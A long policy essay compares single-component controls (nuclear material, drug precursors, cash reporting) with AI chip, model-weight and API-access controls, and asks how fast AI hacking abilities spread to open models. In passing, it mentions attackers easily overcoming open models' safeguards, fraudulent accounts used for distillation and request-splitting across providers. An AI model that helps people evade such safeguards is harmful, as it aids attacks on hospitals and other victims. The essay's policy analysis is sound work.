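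Firms that share information about methods can fix the same weakness together, but they still would not notice one person using three of their services. To do that, they would have to compare customers, or at least suspicious requests. Rival companies would then learn who buys from whom, and a few large providers could set the terms on which anyone gets access to advanced AI. A customer wrongly flagged by one company could lose access to all of them, with nowhere to appeal. Comparing identities would also conflict with a commitment Anthropic made to its users in an earlier version of its help page, *Identity verification on Claude*, that identity data would stay between the user, Persona and Anthropic unless the law required disclosure.

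Stronger identity checks would make it more expensive to open thousands of accounts, since each would need a different person's document and face. They would do less to enforce a rule like the June directive. TechRadar's *Claude wants your passport as identity verification to access certain capabilities* reports that Anthropic's check accepts a driving licence, which does not generally prove nationality. Even a foreign passport would not show whether its holder counts as American under the export rules, because those rules treat permanent residents as Americans. The checks also shut out some honest people, including those with no accepted document, and TechRadar found users worried about what would happen to their data.

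Vetting in advance avoids many of these problems because the numbers are small. Anthropic can know 200 organisations individually, speak to their security staff and notice when one behaves oddly. But a model that only 200 organisations can use does not directly help an ordinary hospital find the security flaws in its own software. Vetting also gives whoever draws up the list considerable power over which firms and countries benefit.

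### When an open model will do

All of these measures work only if the user needs the provider's model. After the June directive, Anthropic tried the method from Amazon's report on other models. Several weaker models, including the Chinese open-weight model Kimi K2.7, found the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tried could write the same demonstration code. Anthropic had an interest in showing that the government had overreacted, but if its tests are right, the directive kept foreigners from an ability they could get by downloading a free model.

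Controlling API access still protects capabilities found only in the best closed models. In their Lawfare essay, Graylin and Rosenwasser cite an independent evaluation of an earlier Kimi model, which was released about two months after the American models it was compared with. The Kimi model was competitive on structured cybersecurity tasks but worse at discovering and exploiting vulnerabilities. Anthropic says that Mythos 5 is better at such work than all but the most skilled human experts. Restricting such a model to vetted partners therefore gives defenders the same few months' head start as guarding its weights.

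Many attackers do not need the most advanced AI models. Eric Loui of the security company CrowdStrike, which tracks dozens of hacking groups that hand decisions to AI agents, said that these groups do well with older open models whose safeguards "are easy to overcome". Johnson (2026), in *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks*, reports one of Loui's examples, an attack on a healthcare organisation in Argentina in which an agent given only rudimentary instructions found and exploited a weakness within 90 minutes.

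The power to withdraw a model also gives honest customers a reason not to depend on it. Okhodjaev, who writes about institutions in Central Asia, regards Chinese open-weight models as the obvious fallback for a bank or ministry that lost Fable 5 overnight, though a bank worried about American sanctions would have to treat a Chinese model as a compliance risk.

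## Why have some single-component controls held and others not?

International controls on enriched uranium and plutonium have lasted better than the receiver rule, partly because a government that wants a nuclear weapon has no comparable alternative to those materials. A bank that loses access to one AI model, by contrast, can usually switch to another. American controls on drug ingredients and on large cash payments also depend on a single component, but both have done worse than the nuclear controls, for different reasons.

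### Nuclear material

Uranium-235, the form of uranium that can sustain an explosive chain reaction, makes up only about 0.7 percent of natural uranium. The rest is chemically almost identical, so a plant must separate the two by their small difference in weight, usually by passing uranium gas through thousands of fast-spinning centrifuges. Plutonium barely exists in nature. It forms in reactor fuel, and extracting it means handling intensely radioactive material behind heavy shielding. Producing either material takes large installations, specialised equipment and years of work.

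The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspects nuclear sites and tracks the material in them. It measures this material in "significant quantities", the approximate amounts from which it cannot rule out someone making a nuclear explosive. In its safeguards glossary, it also estimates how long a state would need to turn each material into the metal parts of a weapon, assuming the state had already tested the necessary facilities and made the weapon's other components.

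| Material | Significant quantity | Estimated conversion time |
|---|---|---|
| Plutonium metal | 8 kg | 7–10 days |
| Highly enriched uranium metal (20% uranium-235 or more) | 25 kg of uranium-235 | 7–10 days |
| Either material in spent reactor fuel | As above | 1–3 months |
| Natural or low-enriched uranium | 75 kg of uranium-235 | 3–12 months |

The IAEA's conversion times serve the same purpose as "readily" in American gun law, because they measure how close an incomplete item is to a working one. ATF declined to define "readily" with a number, but the IAEA can publish its numbers because nobody can redesign plutonium to fall outside the definition.

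A government could still try to stay below the line by taking a little at a time. The IAEA calls this protracted diversion. Inspectors look for it by comparing the records with what they measure over a whole accounting period:

material unaccounted for = (opening stock + additions − removals) − closing stock

If a plant starts with 500 kg of plutonium, receives 100 kg, ships 60 kg and has 532 kg left, then 8 kg is missing. The answer is the same whether a thief took it all in one night or 0.67 kg a month for a year. The method is weaker at very large plants. If a plant handles 8 tonnes of plutonium a year and measures it to within 1 percent, the error could reach 80 kg, or ten significant quantities, so inspectors also rely on seals and cameras.

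The IAEA's significant quantities are partly a compromise over money. Moore (2025) explains in *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"* that a bomb can require less material than a significant quantity, contrary to common belief. The US Department of Energy uses 4 kg for plutonium, half the IAEA's figure. If the IAEA also used 4 kg, Moore writes, it would have to inspect about twice as often. The agency is chronically short of funds, so changing the number is a political matter among its member states.

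The best-known evasion of nuclear controls involved equipment for making fissile material. Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, worked for a Dutch engineering firm in the 1970s and took home designs for enrichment centrifuges. He helped build Pakistan's nuclear programme and later sold centrifuge technology to Iran, North Korea and Libya. His network spread the work among workshops and trading companies in several countries. Many of the parts did not look like nuclear equipment on their own, and an export officer who saw one shipment had no way to connect it to the others. A Malaysian factory that made thousands of the parts said it had believed they were for the oil and gas industry. This was decomposition, as with gun kits, but the buyer was assembling a machine for making the controlled component rather than the component itself.

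Libya got little for its money. In October 2003 American and allied officials stopped a ship carrying centrifuge parts to Libya, and that December the country gave up its weapons programme before it had a working enrichment plant. Iran and North Korea did enrich uranium, but both had to build an industry to do so. The network's known customers were all governments.

Until the 1991 Gulf War, nuclear inspectors mostly checked the material that governments declared, and they missed enrichment facilities that Iraq had built in secret. A reform the IAEA began in 1993 led to a 1997 model agreement that gives inspectors more power to check whether a state's declarations are complete as well as correct. A regulator that counts one component learns about the known stock, but someone still has to search for the rest.

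The International Atomic Energy Agency applied safeguards in 190 states in 2024, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024*. In India, Israel and Pakistan, which all have nuclear weapons, its inspections cover only particular items and sites. In 1963, President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 states might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s, but only nine have them today. Alliances and treaties explain some of that difference, and nobody can say precisely how much the controls on nuclear material contributed. But no private group is known to have built a nuclear explosive, and the most obvious reason is that the material is hard to get.

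### Drug precursors

A precursor is a chemical that becomes part of a finished drug. Precursors often have legal uses, and illegal producers divert them from ordinary trade, so governments license sellers, limit sales and require records.

In one of the most successful interventions of this kind, the US government acted against suppliers of methamphetamine precursors in mid-1995 and abruptly interrupted the market. In *The War on Drugs*, Dobkin and Nicosia (2009) measured the market, drug-related health problems and crime before and after.

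| Measure | Change after the action | Recovery |
|---|---|---|
| Price | Tripled | Back to its original level within 4 months |
| Purity | Fell from 90% to 20% | Near its old level within 18 months |
| Hospital admissions | Fell 50% | Near their old level within 18 months |
| Treatment admissions | Fell 35% | Near their old level within 18 months |
| Felony methamphetamine arrests | Fell 50% | Near their old level within 18 months |

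Methamphetamine use among people under arrest also fell by 55 percent. Property and violent crime did not fall substantially.

The study had no randomly chosen comparison group, so other drugs served as a check. Hospital admissions for heroin, cocaine and marijuana did not change, so a general decline in drug use or a change in hospital reporting is an unlikely explanation. It is harder to tell which restriction on methamphetamine precursors was responsible. A federal law that tightened precursor sales took effect in August 1995, and other researchers attribute a 68-percentage-point fall in purity to it, almost the same as the 70 points that Dobkin and Nicosia attribute to the action against suppliers. Both groups are probably describing the same collapse, and in either case a restriction on precursors caused it.

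In a passage quoted by Shostack in *It's hard to change a market*, Dobkin and Nicosia attributed the success to a "highly concentrated input supply market". They expected it to be difficult to repeat with cocaine and heroin, whose supply was less centralised. Later evidence suggests otherwise. In *Does regulating drug precursors affect illicit drug markets?* (2025), Giommoni, Stuart Jepsen and Murray reviewed 26 studies of 37 interventions and judged 14 effective. The effects on methamphetamine typically lasted four months to two years. After a 1989 American law, the heroin supply was disrupted for two to five years, and the effects of a 2006 rule on a chemical used in cocaine production lasted at least seven.

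The review attributes the difference to how easily producers can find substitutes. Methamphetamine producers can change their ingredients or methods and move elsewhere fairly easily, while heroin and cocaine producers have fewer chemicals to choose from and cannot move production as readily. The 1995 shock was large because there were few suppliers, but its effect did not last.

The evidence is thin, with one study of heroin and three of cocaine. Giommoni (2024), in *The impact of precursor regulations on illicit drug markets*, criticised the research team behind much of this work for assuming too readily when each rule took effect and for neglecting other explanations. The 2025 review proposes checking whether cocaine prices and purity also changed in other countries after the 2006 American rule. Every country gets its cocaine from South America, so a cut in supply should have affected them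 too.

Interventions aimed at large suppliers worked more often than limits on shops, because large producers do not buy their ingredients from pharmacies. The review found that 5 of 10 wholesale rules and both closures of companies that diverted precursors were effective, compared with 7 of 25 rules on retail sales.

Decomposition also undermined the American rules on methamphetamine precursors. *Are Supply-Side Drug Control Efforts Effective?* (Dobkin, Nicosia and Weinberg, 2013) describes a series of federal laws passed from 1988 to 2000. Each left some commercial form of the precursors unregulated, and producers switched to that form. Between 2004 and 2006, 35 states limited sales of the over-the-counter medicines that producers had turned to, and most also required buyers to show identification. The paper estimates that the state laws cut the number of methamphetamine laboratories by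 36 percent and domestic production by about 25 percent. But it found no rise in price and no fall in use, probably because imports from Mexico replaced the lost output. Another study in the 2025 review estimated that the controls more than doubled domestic production costs, but that imports offset 62 to 83 percent of the resulting effect on prices.

The laws still did some good by reducing the number of home laboratories, which poison their surroundings. They were less useful for reducing drug use, because foreign producers could get the restricted input elsewhere.

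Chemists now also make "designer precursors" to fall outside the lists of regulated chemicals, much as sellers designed unfinished receivers to fall outside ATF's definition. Many of these chemicals have no legitimate use. Midgette and Reuter (2024) argue that synthetic drugs are harder to control than plant-based ones partly because producers can choose from many substitute precursors. None of the studies in the 2025 review covers fentanyl, the synthetic opioid behind many American overdose deaths, so it is unclear whether the earlier successes would carry over to it.

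### Cash reports

In 1862 Congress taxed bank cheques of twenty dollars or more at two cents each. Someone who owed twenty dollars could avoid the tax by writing two cheques for ten, which the Supreme Court considered legal. Money is easier to divide than most regulated things, because two halves of a sum are worth as much as the whole.

The Bank Secrecy Act of 1970 faced the same difficulty. Treasury rules under the act require banks to report any cash transaction of more than $10,000. The report gives investigators a record of where large sums enter the banking system, but it does not stop the transaction. Customers could avoid a report by making several smaller deposits, so in 1986 Congress made it a crime to split a transaction to evade the report, a practice lawyers call structuring.

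The U.S. Supreme Court case *Ratzlaf v. United States* (1994) is an example of this. In October 1988, Waldemar Ratzlaf lost $160,000 at blackjack in a Reno, Nevada casino. He returned a week later with $100,000 in cash. A casino official told him that the casino had to report cash payments above $10,000 but could accept a cashier's cheque (one that a bank issues and guarantees) without a report. The casino lent him a limousine and an employee, and he went from bank to bank buying cheques for less than $10,000 each. He would have needed at least eleven to convert the whole sum.

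Ratzlaf admitted that he knew about the reports and had meant to avoid them, but said he had not known that splitting the money was a crime. The statute punished only people who violated it "willfully", and before 1993 the federal appeals courts had consistently rejected this defence, according to the Justice Department's *Criminal Resource Manual*. The Supreme Court accepted the defence by five votes to four. Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg wrote that splitting cash is "not inevitably nefarious". A shopkeeper might bring $9,500 to the bank twice a week to reduce the risk of a tax audit, and other people might fear that a report would attract burglars or reveal their wealth to a former spouse. If the law did not require proof that people knew they were breaking it, it would punish many whom Congress had not had in mind.

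Congress changed the law later in 1994. Prosecutors now have to prove that a person split the transaction to evade the report, but not that the person knew splitting was illegal. This made the offence easier to prosecute, but it also exposed the kind of people Ginsburg had described. The tax authorities seized money from small businesses whose only suspected offence was a pattern of deposits below the reporting threshold. In 2014 they said they would generally stop doing so when the money came from a legal source.

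Cash reporting survived because Congress stopped relying on the reporting threshold alone and also banned splitting transactions to avoid it. The ban can cover any number of small transactions, but someone first has to notice that they are connected. A bank can see repeated deposits of $9,500 in one account but not the deposits the same customer makes at ten other banks, just as an AI company cannot see the requests a user sends to its competitors.

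### Conditions for a durable control

These cases suggest that a single-component control is likely to last when the component meets five conditions:

- **It is necessary.** Nobody can get the capability without it.
- **It has no close substitute.** No other part or method does the same job nearly as well.
- **It cannot be usefully divided.** People gain nothing by getting it in pieces or small amounts.
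- **Officials can recognise and count it.** They can tell the component from ordinary goods and know when some is missing.
- **It is costly to remake.** People outside the regulated trade cannot easily produce their own.

The list is this reference's own, drawn from a few cases with known outcomes, and none of the regulators described above uses it. It overlaps with the four properties by which Sastry and colleagues judged compute, but it omits the concentration of suppliers, which makes a control easier to start, as in 1995. The other conditions have more to do with how long a control lasts. The list also omits enforcement. The precursor studies did not examine in depth how strictly officials applied each rule, so some controls may have failed because enforcement was weak.

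Enriched uranium and plutonium meet all five conditions fairly well. A thief can take plutonium in small amounts but needs several kilograms for a bomb, and an inspector can add up the losses. Methamphetamine precursors fall short mainly because producers can switch to substitutes, and cash falls short because people can split large sums into small ones.

The scores below for guns and AI are judgements too.

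| Condition | Firearm receivers | AI chips | Model weights | API access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Necessary | Strong: every ordinary gun needs the part | Strong: leading models need them for training and large-scale use | Strong: no copy of the model runs without them | Partial: only for models whose weights the developer keeps private |
| No close substitute | Strong: no other part does the same job | Partial: larger numbers of weaker chips can do the work at higher cost | Weak: open models have followed within about a year | Weak: an open model is good enough for many tasks |
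| Cannot be usefully divided | Weak: makers split its functions or sell it unfinished | Partial: buyers can spread purchases and rentals, but still need the same total | Partial: a fragment is useless, but a thief can copy the file in pieces | Weak: users can spread requests over accounts and companies |
| Can be recognised and counted | Partial: finished receivers have serial numbers, but blanks are hard to classify | Partial: makers know what they sell, but resale is hard to follow | Weak: copying leaves nothing missing | Partial: providers log requests but may not know who sent them |
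| Costly to remake | Weak: a person can print or finish one at home | Strong: few firms can make them, and China's output is limited | Partial: training from scratch is expensive, but distillation into an open model is cheap | Weak: a banned user can open or buy another account |

The scores should not be added up, because doing badly on one criterion can be enough to make a control fail. Receivers score as well as chips on necessity and better on substitutes, but they do badly overall because a hobbyist can make one cheaply. For the same reason, even the broader 2022 rule had almost no effect on home printing.

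Model weights show why it matters whether officials can count a component. The IAEA's accounting formula can detect missing plutonium because plutonium that leaves a plant is no longer there. If a thief copied a model's weights, the formula would show no loss, because the original file would still be in place. A company can instead watch for the file leaving its network, but after a theft it cannot tell from its own copies how many others exist.

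API access scores worst, but the table measures only how well each control holds against people trying to evade it. A provider's ability to refuse individual requests is useful even when some users evade the control. Access to a closed model well ahead of every open one would also score better on substitutes, until open models caught up.

### Are chips like uranium?

Advocates of international control over AI chips often cite uranium as a precedent, and chips do score best of the four. Critics object that the two have very different ordinary uses. Bulk uranium is used mainly to generate electricity or make weapons, and inspectors can watch the mines, enrichment plants and reactors without monitoring the households and factories that use the electricity. The same AI chip, by contrast, can train a language model, answer customers' questions, forecast the weather or choose which video to show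 next.

An official would need to know what each chip is computing to stop the dangerous uses and permit the ordinary ones. That could expose the private work of companies, hospitals and individuals, and critics say nobody has found a technical method to identify the dangerous uses while keeping the rest private. They also fear the power of whoever runs such a system, because a government could use its control over who gets computing power against its opponents in a way that control of reactor fuel does not allow.

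Defenders of chip controls can reply that a regulator can count chips without checking what they are used for, and that most people will never buy a data-centre chip. The American threshold for remote access, for instance, is far above the eight chips a student might rent. Similarly, the IAEA can assess how much nuclear material a state has, and how quickly the state could use it in a weapon, without judging the state's intentions.

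This reply works well for rules about who may accumulate large amounts of computing power, but less well for proposals that would stop some uses of a data centre and allow others. An inspector can tell reactor fuel from bomb material by its enrichment. Most power reactors use uranium enriched to less than 5 percent, and the IAEA treats material below 20 percent as unsuitable for direct use in a weapon. Chips have no such mark, since an H200 that serves customers today can train a model tomorrow. A worldwide pause on large training runs would therefore require a way to see what data centres are doing. The American remote-access rule already has this problem because it exempts recommendation systems.

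The comparison between computing power and uranium also weakens over time. The IAEA has used the same significant quantities for uranium since its first safeguards glossary in 1980, because the physics of a chain reaction does not change. The computing power needed for a given AI ability, however, has been falling about threefold a year. If that rate continued for five years, an ability that now takes 10²⁵ FLOP of training would take about 4 × 10²² FLOP, which 100 H100s could supply in roughly ten days. A regulator who wanted to restrict that ability, rather than only track the most capable models, would have to monitor smaller and smaller buyers. Critics' concerns about privacy would grow as more people were monitored.

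## Is a control that can be evaded still worth having?

None of the AI controls in the last section's table meets all five conditions, so some people will evade each of them. A government deciding whether to keep one has to weigh its effect on those people against the burden it puts on everyone else.

Evading a control usually takes extra money or effort. Smuggled chips cost more than legal ones, and a person who can no longer order a pistol kit has to learn to print a frame or find a seller willing to break the law. Police recoveries of ghost guns levelled off after the 2022 rule, perhaps partly because of it. Evasion also leaves evidence. The smugglers in the Texas case put an invented brand's labels on Nvidia's chips, and Anthropic uncovered the distillation campaigns by linking fraudulent accounts. Nobody would have needed the labels or the accounts without a rule to evade, and investigators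 would have had less to find.

Critics think the drawbacks of such controls outweigh the benefits. In *Regulating AI Development*, a Hoover Institution working paper, Koonin (2026) warns that attempts at comprehensive control waste resources, burden the companies that comply and produce an "illusion of safety without substance". An official who believes that chip controls keep a dangerous ability from hostile groups may see less need to pay for hospital security. The burden can also fall on the wrong companies. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that the White House's voluntary review examines certain closed models for cyber risk but apparently does not yet cover open ones.

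A control can also make misuse harder to detect. In June 2026 hackers on Russian-language forums were discussing how easily they could get round the safeguards of GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, according to Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026). When someone switches from Claude to a downloaded model, Anthropic can no longer log what they do. Better checks give customers who want to misuse a model more reason to leave, although some of them would have chosen the free model anyway.

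Strict control takes great effort even when it succeeds. Nuclear nonproliferation, for example, took decades of diplomacy and even military confrontation, according to an essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University.

### Why an ability spreads while the leaders stay ahead

The value of delay depends on how fast an ability spreads. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, describe the process with a simple model:

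p = fₐ(fₕ(i))

A developer invests i dollars. The function fₕ converts dollars into computing operations, and fₐ converts operations into a model with performance p. Both functions improve over time because chips get cheaper and training methods get better. For example, training an image classifier to 93 percent accuracy on a standard test cost more than $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021.

Suppose a model with some dangerous ability costs $100 million to train, and the cost of matching it then falls fourfold a year, the rate Ord cited for models as good as GPT-4.

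| Years since the first such model | Cost of matching it | What a leader's $100 million would have cost at the start |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $100 million | $100 million |
| 1 | $25 million | $400 million |
| 2 | $6.3 million | $1.6 billion |
| 3 | $1.6 million | $6.4 billion |
| 5 | $98,000 | $102 billion |

A company with $10 million to spend reaches the ability after about 20 months, and a small group with $100,000 after five years. Pilz and colleagues call this the access effect. The last column shows what they call the performance effect, in which a leader who keeps spending $100 million gets a better model every year. In practice, leaders have raised their spending, which widens the gap. The largest developers are therefore usually the first to encounter a dangerous ability, and Pilz and colleagues conclude that overseeing them can address the most severe risks "at least for a time".

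The lead matters less once better performance stops being useful. Software has read handwritten digits with over 99 percent accuracy since the early 2000s, so a bigger budget buys almost nothing there. An old model may likewise be all an attacker needs to break into a badly defended clinic. The table also assumes that everybody trains their own model. The group with $100,000 would no longer have to wait five years if a developer published the weights of a model that has the ability sooner.

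### Preparing during the interval

In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025), Helen Toner proposes a use for this interval and separates two aims that policymakers often confuse. A government with a frontier target wants to follow the most advanced systems, wherever the frontier is. One with a fixed-capability target wants to keep a particular ability, such as helping a novice to engineer smallpox, away from people who would use it. Controls on large amounts of compute suit a frontier target but fail against a fixed capability, because the compute needed to reach it keeps shrinking.

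Toner asks readers to imagine that the amount of uranium needed for a bomb fell every year. Inspectors would eventually have to watch anyone with a large plot of land, because ordinary soil contains a little uranium.

Toner calls the time between an ability's appearance at the frontier and its wide availability an "adaptation buffer". Governments would use it to train the operators of power grids and water systems, build the best models into defensive software, plan for recovery from large cyberattacks, screen orders for synthetic DNA and prepare vaccines that work against many pathogens. They can lengthen the buffer by delaying the release of open models or by forecasting an ability earlier. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) had made a similar case for reducing the harm that a given spread of AI causes, because limiting the spread becomes less feasible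 as the number of developers grows.

The plan has weak points, most of which Toner admits. Several threats could arrive at once, or a new technique could suddenly make models that people have already downloaded much better at hacking. Toner does not offer the plan as an answer to AI systems that escape human control. Biological threats may be even harder to handle. Pilz and colleagues note that even a very capable model might not find a cure for a toxic agent that somebody designed with a weaker model. In that case, defenders have to use the delay to build up physical defences, such as stocks of protective equipment.

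### An ability that spread in four months

The example with the clearest dates comes from hacking. Anthropic released Opus 4.6 in February 2026, and Z.ai published GLM-5.2 in June. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) gave both models 70 short hacking tasks, from novice to expert level, and found that they performed similarly. CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, also judged the two models' cyber abilities to be similar.

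The open model, GLM-5.2, was further behind on a longer test. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* describes a simulated company network that a model must break into in 32 steps, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in November 2025. This put it nearly seven months behind, compared with four months on the shorter test. The lag was six to ten months for most of 2025. Neither result shows that a model could break into a well-run company's network, since the simulated network has no staff watching for intruders.

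Five months after Opus 4.5 was released, DeepSeek's open V4-Pro matched it on the short tasks at a lower price. A task that both models solved every time cost $12.50 with Opus 4.5 and $0.28 with V4-Pro.

Between February and June, attackers could use Opus 4.6 only through a service that could record their requests and ban them. Defenders had those four months to use the same model on their own software while Anthropic could still monitor everyone else's use. A software maker can do a lot in that time. CryptoSlate's *Firefox finds 20 year old bug and patches 14 months of fixes* reports that Mozilla fixed 423 security bugs in Firefox in April 2026, after it got access to Anthropic's stronger Mythos Preview, compared with about 420 in the previous 14 months. A hospital with old equipment and a small technical staff can do much less. Most of the projects on Toner's list would also take longer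 than four months, so a government would have to start them when it can forecast the ability rather than wait until the first model has it.

In April, Anthropic gave Mythos Preview only to a small group of major technology companies, hoping they would have time to secure their products first, Fortune (2026) reported. The security executive Alex Stamos expected open models to catch up in about six months, according to Platformer's *Why Anthropic’s new model has cybersecurity experts rattled*. By June, Uren (2026) thought open models had closed enough of the gap to settle the argument over restricting Mythos, as he wrote in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*.

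Later tests suggest that both were a little early. In July the American standards agency NIST (2026) reported that the open-weight Kimi K3 had completed AISI's 32-step attack in one of ten attempts, while the best closed models completed it in six or seven. In October Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* rated Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3, level with the best closed models of six to seven months earlier. GLM-5.3 was announced in August, so the comparison is with closed models from January or February, before Mythos Preview.

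Z.ai published more flattering results, including a higher score than Anthropic's Fable 5 on one public test of finding known flaws. Such results depend heavily on the choice of test. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found that open models lagged by four to six months on public tests and eight to ten on private ones, whose questions developers cannot see in advance.

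Frontier AI models have meanwhile advanced. KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* reports that by 1 December two models had solved the hardest hacking test AISI had built, which contained no deliberately planted flaw.

### Did defenders use the time?

Good evidence would show that defenders fixed serious flaws before open models could find them, that users installed the fixes, and that organisations that prepared suffered fewer successful attacks than similar ones that did not. There is some evidence of the fixes, but little that users installed them, and no one has published a comparison of attacks on the two groups of organisations.

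Anthropic keeps a public count of the flaws its models have found in open-source software, which many other products depend on. Openwall (2026), a security mailing list, has the figures for May, and Anthropic (2026) has those for November.

| | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Projects that received reports | 281 | 680 |
| Vulnerabilities reported | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Known to be patched | 97 | 629 |
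| Share patched | 6% | 12% |
| Reported, no known patch | 1,499 | 4,458 |

Maintainers, the often unpaid people who look after such software, released about three fixes a day over those months while Anthropic sent them about 21 reports a day, and the backlog tripled. These numbers exaggerate the danger somewhat, since more than half of the November reports went out before anyone outside Anthropic had checked them, and a patch takes time to write. But finding flaws is clearly no longer the slow part. Aspen Digital notes that several maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down because they lacked the people to design fixes. Early access to a strong model does little for a project with nobody to act on the model's findings, and money for maintainers might have helped more.

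In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the security writer Bruce Schneier (2026) denied that Mythos finds flaws better than other models do, and criticized Anthropic for asking to be trusted without publishing details. The company now publishes details of each flaw once its disclosure period ends, which answers part of the complaint.

Large software makers did better. *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reports that Horne, who heads Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, said in November that the Linux kernel project had patched more than a thousand vulnerabilities in a month. But a fix protects nobody until users install it, and attackers can use it to find the flaw. Epoch AI found that GLM-5.3 could build working attacks, for about $1,000 each, from Firefox fixes that Mozilla had published but not yet sent to users.

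Attacks did not immediately follow the spread of these abilities. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reports that by late September officials had seen no rise in attacks to match the record rate of patching. By 24 November they had seen a marked rise, but they believed that ordinary good practice would have prevented nearly all of it. Martin quotes their example of a forgotten key, which might once have gone unnoticed for years but which an automated tool can now find in minutes. Many organisations evidently had time to take basic precautions that were years old but did not.

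The effect of chip controls is even harder to judge. Wiblin quotes Toner's remark that there has been very little agreement on what the controls are for. They have partly worked if the goal was to limit how much compute China has, but if the goal was to give America time, judging them would require someone to specify what America needed to finish in that time.

### Who is delayed, and by how much?

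An average lag hides large differences between adversaries. A man who wants a pistol this weekend, a gang that wants a steady income and a government with an intelligence service all face the same rule, but they differ in patience, money and skill. The entries below are rough judgements based on the cases in this and earlier sections.

| Control | Impulsive individual | Criminal group | State |
|---|---|---|---|
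| Checks on gun kits | May give up | Short delay: uses another buyer, theft or a printer | No effect |
| Checks on API accounts | Refusals and bans may be enough | Short delay: buys resold access | Short delay: uses false companies and accounts |
| Guarded weights | Up to a year, until a home computer can run a comparable model | Four to seven months, until an open model catches up | About the same, unless its spies steal the file sooner |
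| Chip controls | No effect | Almost no effect | Years, for the largest amounts of compute |

An obstacle can permanently stop someone acting on impulse, because the impulse may pass before they get round it. State laws on methamphetamine ingredients worked in roughly this way, reducing home production much more than they hurt organised producers abroad. A criminal group treats the same obstacle as a business cost. Raising that cost still protects some victims, because the least profitable attacks are no longer worth carrying out.

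Chip controls work the other way round. Toner points out that they are useless for stopping a person with eight chips in a basement but much more realistic for limiting who can assemble hundreds of thousands. They are therefore the wrong policy for a government whose stated purpose is to stop lone terrorists.

The most worrying adversary, a patient individual or small group that wants to cause mass deaths, fits none of the columns. Such people need only a few good answers, not a steady supply, and will wait for the right open model. Delay does not discourage them, so it helps only if somebody builds defences in the meantime.

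### Can any one country hold the frontier back?

Koonin argues that no single jurisdiction can restrain frontier development, for three reasons. A government cannot verify what others are doing, since models are files and a data centre for advertising looks much like one for training. Countries will abandon any agreement that deprives them of a military or economic advantage. And AI brings so many benefits, in fields such as medicine and farming, that voters would not put up with restraint for long. A laboratory that disliked its supervisors could also move abroad or publish its weights. Koonin would rather spend on defences, require American developers to document their models' abilities for the government, and keep the United States ahead.

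The argument about self-interest is the strongest. Washington, for example, allowed Nvidia to sell H200s to China in return for a payment. The argument about verification proves less than Koonin claims. "A credit card and a cloud account will suffice", he writes, but his example, a model with 70 billion parameters trained on rented machines, is of catching up with an ability that already exists. A run of about that size over the internet fell far short of California's threshold. Frontier training needs a huge number of advanced chips, which are much harder to hide, and a laboratory that moved abroad would still need them. Toner says in an interview with 80,000 Hours that China cannot make enough chips to supply every country American companies may not sell to, despite those companies' warnings that it will.

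The best reply to Koonin is that a country can act on the few companies that will have an ability first, even though it cannot prevent the ability from spreading. Shaw, Herzog and Potter (2026), in *Anticipatory Arms Control for the AI Age*, observe that these companies' decisions about releasing a model can directly affect risk. A staged release need not slow research, which answers Koonin's objection that regulation hands the lead to rivals. Anthropic, for example, kept developing models while it restricted Mythos Preview. The defences Koonin wants take time to build, which is another reason to stage releases. He also supports one single-component control himself, the screening of DNA orders for dangerous sequences.

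He expects restraint to put openly governed countries at a disadvantage while others carry on. But according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), Z.ai held back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks in August because the model was so good at exploiting security flaws. It gave selected security partners access first. Two weeks is very little time to patch anything, though no American rule required Z.ai to wait.

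## How can rules be written so that splitting does not defeat them?

A government can still write an imperfect control so that people gain less by dividing a project into parts. ATF did this when it began to judge a gun kit together with its tools and instructions, and Congress did it by making it a crime to split cash deposits to avoid reporting requirements. For AI, lawmakers have begun to add up the compute used at different stages of a model's development and to judge models by their abilities. Researchers have also proposed regulating whole companies and building limits into chips.

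### Adding the pieces together

An AI project is easy to split where one company stops training a model and another continues. European rules treat the two companies differently. If the original provider trains its model further, even after release, or has someone else do so on its behalf, all the compute counts towards the same model, according to the law firm Orrick's summary, *EU Commission* (2025).

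A company that modifies somebody else's model becomes the provider of a new one only if it changes the model significantly. The European Commission judges this case by case. According to *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025), the Commission generally presumes a significant change when the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. Even then, the new provider's duties are limited to its own modification.

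Suppose Company A trains a model with 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP, just under the European threshold of 10²⁵. The effect of further training depends on who does it.

| Who trains the model further | Compute added (FLOP) | How the European rule treats it |
|---|---|---|
| Company A, or a contractor working for A | 2 × 10²⁴ | One model with 1.1 × 10²⁵, above the threshold |
| Company B, independently | 2 × 10²⁴ | 22% of the original, so B has no provider's duties and A stays below the threshold |
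| Company B, independently | 4 × 10²⁴ | 44% of the original, so B becomes a provider, but only for its modification |
| Companies B, C and D, one after another | 2.7 × 10²⁴ each | 30% of the original each, so none of them becomes a provider |

In the last row, the finished model has been trained with a total of 1.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP, well above the threshold, and nobody has had to notify the Commission. If the Commission noticed the model, it could still find that one of the companies had changed it significantly. A limit lower than a third would catch more of these cases. But it would also make an AI provider of a hospital that adapts a model to its own records, and the Commission's *General FAQ* presents the high limit as a way to spare most such users from this.

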